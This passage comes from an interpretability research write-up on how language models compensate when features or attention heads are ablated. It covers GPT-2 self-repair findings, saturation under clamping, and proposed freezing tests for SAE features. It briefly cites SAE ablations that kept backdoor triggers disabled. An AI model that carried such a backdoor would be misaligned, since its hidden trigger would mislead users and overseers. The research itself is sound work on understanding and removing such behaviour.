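The second step has about a quarter to a third more effect than the first in every model. After that, the effect per step grows slightly in Llama and shrinks in the other three. Other parts of the network evidently saturate too. On this task, using up the network's compensation could at most add modestly to the advantage a clamp already has from its size.

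None of the doses strengthens the signal for the correct verdict beyond its natural level, so the experiments can't show whether raising a feature triggers less compensation than lowering it. Rushing and Nanda fed a GPT-2 Medium head's output back into its own input at 1, 3 and 5 times its normal size, and the head's contribution fell roughly in proportion. Some components therefore counteract amplification as well as loss. But this head was responding to its own output, and other heads reinforced their own output instead.

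### Information at other token positions

Information can also survive at tokens that the experimenter did not edit. The persona study gives this as one of its reasons for avoiding ablation. A later attention head would then have to move that information to the token where the model makes its prediction.

This counts as compensation only if the later heads change what they do. If they already copy the same information from another token in the unmodified model, the output has two sources, and ablating one leaves the other unchanged. Holding the later layers fixed would separate the two cases, because it stops the heads from changing in response to the ablation but leaves an existing second source in place.

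Ablating the main name-copying heads in GPT-2 plausibly changes the response of the later name-copying heads in layers 10 and 11, because these can still read the name from its original position. Rushing and Nanda found that the later heads start copying names when they receive the input that the main heads normally read. They speculate that the main heads usually leave a signal that the copying is done, and that ablating them removes it.

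Later layers can't always recover what an ablation removed. In the in-context labelling task, zeroing nine features at the last token made most answers wrong, even though every example was still in the prompt and about half of the model's layers came after the ablation. Those layers did not rebuild enough of the lost information from the other tokens.

### Missing measurements on SAE features

None of these three studies ablates an SAE feature and measures how later layers respond. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues listed as an open question whether the network restores missing features as well as logits, which is a related issue. The SAE studies discussed earlier give only indirect evidence, such as the backdoor triggers that stayed disabled after an ablation.

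The test proposed earlier, ablating a feature while holding later layers at their original outputs, would be most useful for features that steer well but have little effect when ablated. It is less suited to features in early and middle layers. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because they work through the layers that follow. Freezing all the later layers would block a feature's normal influence along with any compensation, and could make the ablation's effect look even smaller.

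A better test would freeze only the components that compensate for changes in the feature. Researchers could find them on one set of prompts by moving the feature in small steps from zero to about twice its natural level and recording which later components offset the effect on the output. They would then ablate the feature on new prompts, with and without those components frozen. The steps above the natural level would also show whether the network compensates as strongly for an increase in the feature as for a decrease.
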